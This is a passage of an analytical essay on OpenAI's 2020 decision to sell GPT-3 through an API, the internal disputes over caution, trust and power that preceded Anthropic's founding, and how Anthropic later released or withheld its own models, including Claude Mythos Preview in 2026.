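This is consistent, because if less careful developers were going to build such models anyway, a careful one could build one first, keep quiet and use its lead to make the model safe. But the plan works only if others are going to build such models, the lead lasts long enough to be useful, somebody pays for it, and the people in charge are willing to wait.

Hao disputes that other companies were close behind. She concludes that none, in Silicon Valley or China, would have spent as much on scaling before ChatGPT. If she is right, Amodei was hurrying to stay ahead of rivals who had barely started. Her account of Google and Meta supports her claim about spending, but it is harder to say what their researchers would have achieved within a few more years.

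OpenAI's lead was short. CAMERON told Shevlane that the cost of computing would protect GPT-3 for "a year, at best". Open copies took longer than that. EleutherAI, Leahy's volunteer group, had reached only 20 billion parameters by February 2022, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Large companies caught up sooner, and OpenAI had shown them how by publishing the paper. To keep GPT-3 secret, OpenAI would have had to give up both the paper and the product, and even then people like Irving could have taken the idea to a new employer.

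OpenAI could evidently raise $1 billion from Microsoft without a public product, though it had to promise Microsoft something to sell later. According to Hao, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 in private, and this eased his doubts enough for the investment to go ahead.

The plan to wait finally failed at OpenAI because Amodei ran the training of GPT-3 but not its release. The decision depended on Altman and others who also wanted revenue. Anthropic, whose leaders believed in waiting, later gave the idea a better trial. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. By March 2023, after only about a year, it had begun to deploy Claude. ChatGPT was on the market by then, and the gap between Claude and publicly available models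 had narrowed.

### Does early release teach safety?

In March 2025 OpenAI reopened the argument in a statement of its safety philosophy, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company argued that theory and laboratory experiments were not enough and that it had to test its systems in the real world. It called this iterative deployment, which meant releasing a system, watching what happened and improving the safeguards. OpenAI also criticised its past treatment of GPT-2, saying it had shown "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, as people would if they expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump and wanted to practise for it.

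Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, said this was untrue. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that none of the caution was based on the idea of a sudden jump. In his view, the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He thought the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise keep shipping.

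Brundage was there, and his description fits what OpenAI did in 2019 better than the company's does. This doesn't establish what everyone was thinking, since CAMERON also remembered the withholding as partly practice for more dangerous models. But people can practise for later models without believing they will arrive suddenly. And if GPT-2's slow release produced useful lessons, OpenAI had options in 2020 other than releasing early or learning nothing.

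How much developers learn from a release depends partly on how similar the next model is. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. GPT-3 was a major change from GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if a technology is improving exponentially, developers who respond only to the harm they can already see will respond too late.

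The API is good evidence for a limited version of OpenAI's claim. The company learned about unforeseen misuse in time to correct its rules, because the damage was small enough to survive. But a developer that discovers it has accelerated AI development by starting a race cannot fix this by revising its policy. Developers can also learn some things from use without having paying customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* credited iterative deployment with exposing failures that earlier tests had missed, but the company had found them during limited internal use.

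### What the objectors won and lost

OpenAI made its clearest concessions to caution before the product existed, when it delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and presented it in a way meant to attract little notice. It also withheld the model's weights, as the safety argument required, but it had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

The objectors did not stop the launch. According to Hao, some of them felt that Altman had let them believe they had a say over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 until it was too late to change either. Microsoft received its licence in September 2020. The following year OpenAI turned the ability the objectors had worried about, writing code, into a separate product with its Codex model.

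OpenAI tightened some of its rules in 2021, after Amodei and his colleagues had left. The limits they had asked for in 2020 are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company eventually adopted any of them.

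## How far the dispute explains the founding of Anthropic

A common account of Anthropic's origins is that safety-focused staff left OpenAI in protest at its sale of GPT-3. The dates fit, since the API opened in June 2020 and OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure that December. But people involved have also blamed distrust of OpenAI's leaders and a contest among those leaders for power and credit. These explanations overlap, because someone who wants stricter limits on a product and distrusts the people setting them will also want more say over the decision.

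### The departures

The announcement of 29 December 2020 was friendly. OpenAI (2020) thanked Amodei for nearly five years' work and said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman hoped for a collaborative relationship. Earlier that month, Amodei had told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

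Neither man mentioned a dispute, but departing executives and their employers seldom do, and lawyers were negotiating the terms of the exit. The only hint of disagreement is the remark about product development, which is OpenAI's description of the group's plans. That description matches what Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an early investor, expected. He told Big Technology that he had thought Anthropic would be "a very interesting research lab", and that Amodei had promised to run a very small company.

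In the same announcement, OpenAI also promoted Murati, citing her leadership of the API rollout. She took charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer a key part of her new role. OpenAI did not respond to the departures by separating safety from sales.

Within weeks Daniela Amodei and nearly a dozen others had also left, including Clark and the researcher Chris Olah. One person who left gave Hao a practical reason for the timing that did not depend on OpenAI selling GPT-3. "We're on a clock, you know?" the person said, explaining that each new generation of models would cost more to train, so a group that wanted to compete had to start soon.

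### Disagreement over releases

Amodei and Brockman had disagreed about publicity and sales for years before the API. Hagey and Berber Jin's Wall Street Journal account in To Vima begins with an argument in a San Francisco group house in early 2016. Brockman said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman later saw this exchange as showing a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

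In late 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei regarded selling it to Russia and China as amounting to treason and considered resigning. OpenAI soon dropped the idea, but the quarrel over what the company should sell, and to whom, was more serious than any on record about GPT-3.

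Two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment, according to a press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. In November 2024, Amodei denied that his group left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said they had built the model that OpenAI sold, and that he had been "involved in commercialization" himself. He cared about how a company commercialised its work, and whether it was cautious and honest.

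By then Amodei ran a company that sold models and had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so he had good reason to deny objecting to either practice. But he denied only that he opposed selling models at all, and he may still have disagreed about when to sell them and under what limits.

Big Technology reports that Amodei's group and OpenAI's leaders had very different ideas about releasing and deploying models, and also about personnel and how the company presented itself. Clark said the group spent half its time "trying to convince other people of views that we held". This is a rough recollection, and Clark did not say how much of the persuading concerned GPT-3, but it suggests a long-running conflict that a single launch decision is unlikely to have caused. Some colleagues, however, thought Amodei was too secretive about what the technology might do and too quick to disparage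 projects he didn't believe in.

The best evidence that commerce was part of the disagreement is a memo Amodei wrote in his final weeks at OpenAI. According to To Vima, it described two types of AI company. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including artificial general intelligence. Public-good companies do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities of that technology. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

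Amodei wrote this while he was leaving, so hindsight and later competition cannot have shaped it. It shows that he thought OpenAI had the balance wrong, and that he also wanted to sell something. Hagey and Jin do not say whether the percentages referred to money, staff or something else, so it is impossible to check whether Anthropic has kept to them.

### Distrust of OpenAI's leaders

In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Amodei says there were valid disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He says it was hard to stay because he felt that people at OpenAI were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed. Business Today (2026) still summarised the interview as being about concerns over AI safety and governance.

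Dario Amodei's earlier explanations were milder. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who "really trusted each other" and who believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that more computing power would keep improving models, and that models also needed alignment work. He mentioned neither the API nor any distrust of Altman. In 2025 he told Big Technology that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people", and that anyone working for a dishonest one is "just contributing to something bad".

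Amodei may have become more candid over time, or the rivalry may have affected his memory. According to To Vima, Anthropic staff refer internally to a brand strategy of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, so attacks on Altman's character are useful to Anthropic. But the company's simplest story would be that its founders left over safety. Amodei complicates that story by saying safety disagreements would not have been enough, which is some reason to believe him.

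Hagey and Jin also give specific grounds for the distrust. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Early in 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. According to Fortune (2025), Hao's book reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

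The Journal's reporters interviewed people at both companies, so their account is less one-sided than Hao's, though they do not say who supplied which detail. Two people who stayed at OpenAI in 2020 later reached similar conclusions about Altman. Fortune cites Hao's reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to artificial general intelligence, and that Sutskever did not want Altman's "finger on the button". Murati had led the API rollout and was promoted when Amodei left. Her later view makes it less likely that Amodei invented the complaint as a competitor, though it doesn't prove him right about 2020.

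This explanation fits the GPT-3 launch better than a simple protest against selling does. If Altman did give the objectors a false sense of having a say, as Hao reports, they were angry partly about how he had handled the decision, and they might have resented that even if they had come to accept the product.

### Power and credit

The least flattering explanation is that senior people at OpenAI were fighting over status. To Vima describes a dispute over the language project, which produced the GPT models. Brockman wanted to work on it, and Altman lobbied on his behalf, but Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Brockman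 stayed off the project, but Radford was mortified to find his preferences used in a fight between executives.

Amodei also felt he got too little recognition. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman agreed to make Amodei vice president of research in November 2019, he told the board that Amodei would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei in turn agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

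The truce lasted a few months. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

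The launch cannot have caused these quarrels, because they all happened before the API opened. The fight over the language project came before anyone at OpenAI had even proposed building an API. Amodei would probably have had serious reasons to leave even if OpenAI had never sold GPT-3. The launch may still have strengthened those reasons, since it confirmed that he could build OpenAI's most important model without being able to decide what happened to it.

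Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Hagey and Jin mention no demand for a delay, a veto over releases or stricter rules for API customers. This favours the explanations based on power and distrust, although the two men may have discussed more than the reporters learned. Reporting to the board would also have helped someone mainly worried about safety, because the board controlled the company and Amodei would no longer have had to go through Altman.

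Some people at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety to take control of the company, according to Big Technology. Hao accepts that the two sides disagreed about safety but adds that Amodei also wanted more power to develop AI according to his own values. That seems right, and the two motives are hard to separate. Amodei thought the technology was extremely dangerous and that the people in charge were dishonest, so it was fairly natural for him to want to be in charge himself.

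Brockman's comments on a later crisis suggest the same explanation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he blames the turmoil of November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, on interpersonal tensions that the leaders had not dealt with early enough. He was not speaking about 2020, and because he was involved in the earlier quarrels, he may prefer a personal explanation to one that questions his decisions.

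### What Anthropic did with its own models

Once they had their own company, the founders could release models as they saw fit. If they had objected to selling access at all, Anthropic would probably not have sold it. If they had objected to the timing and the lack of control, Anthropic would probably have sold access but sometimes held models back, even when that cost money.

Anthropic was cautious at first and kept its first Claude model off the market in 2022. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that the company gave selected safety researchers access that year. The delay let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT. This is moderately good evidence of a real difference over when to release models, though a young company might also have waited because its product was not ready.

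By July 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $4.5 billion a year. Amodei told Big Technology that most of it came through the API, either directly or from companies that built Claude into their own products, the same kind of business OpenAI had opened in June 2020. He argued that selling to companies gave Anthropic "a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible", because a drug company would pay for a model with graduate-level biochemistry while an ordinary chatbot user might not notice the difference. That is close to the acceleration the objectors had feared in 2020. Amodei could reply that ChatGPT had already started the race, and that he had always favoured building models quickly.

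An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology in 2025 that the way the company released models, raised money and chose partners was now normal for AI companies, "including at Anthropic". This was largely fair as a description of Anthropic's business. Hao likewise found that year that Anthropic differed from OpenAI more in style than in substance. But the comparison does not settle who was right in 2020, because a practice can become standard when one company adopts it and the others feel they have to follow. It also does not address the complaint about honesty.

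Her verdict fits less well with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to a consortium of technology companies called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Attackers could also use such a model to find these flaws.

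Anthropic still charged for the model. Project Glasswing's participants would pay $25 per million word fragments they sent to it and $125 per million it produced. Gerstenhaber (2026), of Google Cloud, also announced a private preview for a select group of that company's customers. Access was restricted in much the same way as in OpenAI's private beta of 2020. In a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available but eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

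Anthropic's record therefore rules out the idea that its founders objected to selling models as such. The record is consistent with an objection to timing and control, and the best evidence for that is the two occasions when the company held back. But it is also roughly what one would expect if the founders mainly wanted to make the decisions themselves.

Brockman still favoured wider access. He told Stratechery that after Mythos came out there had been an instinct to "restrict access massively", and that defenders had lost time as a result. He also thought it important that a few laboratories should not keep such abilities to themselves forever. The restrictions did hold some defenders back, since a company outside the consortium could not use Mythos Preview to find its own flaws. But wider access would have given attackers the same help, and Brockman himself wanted defenders to have these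 abilities first.
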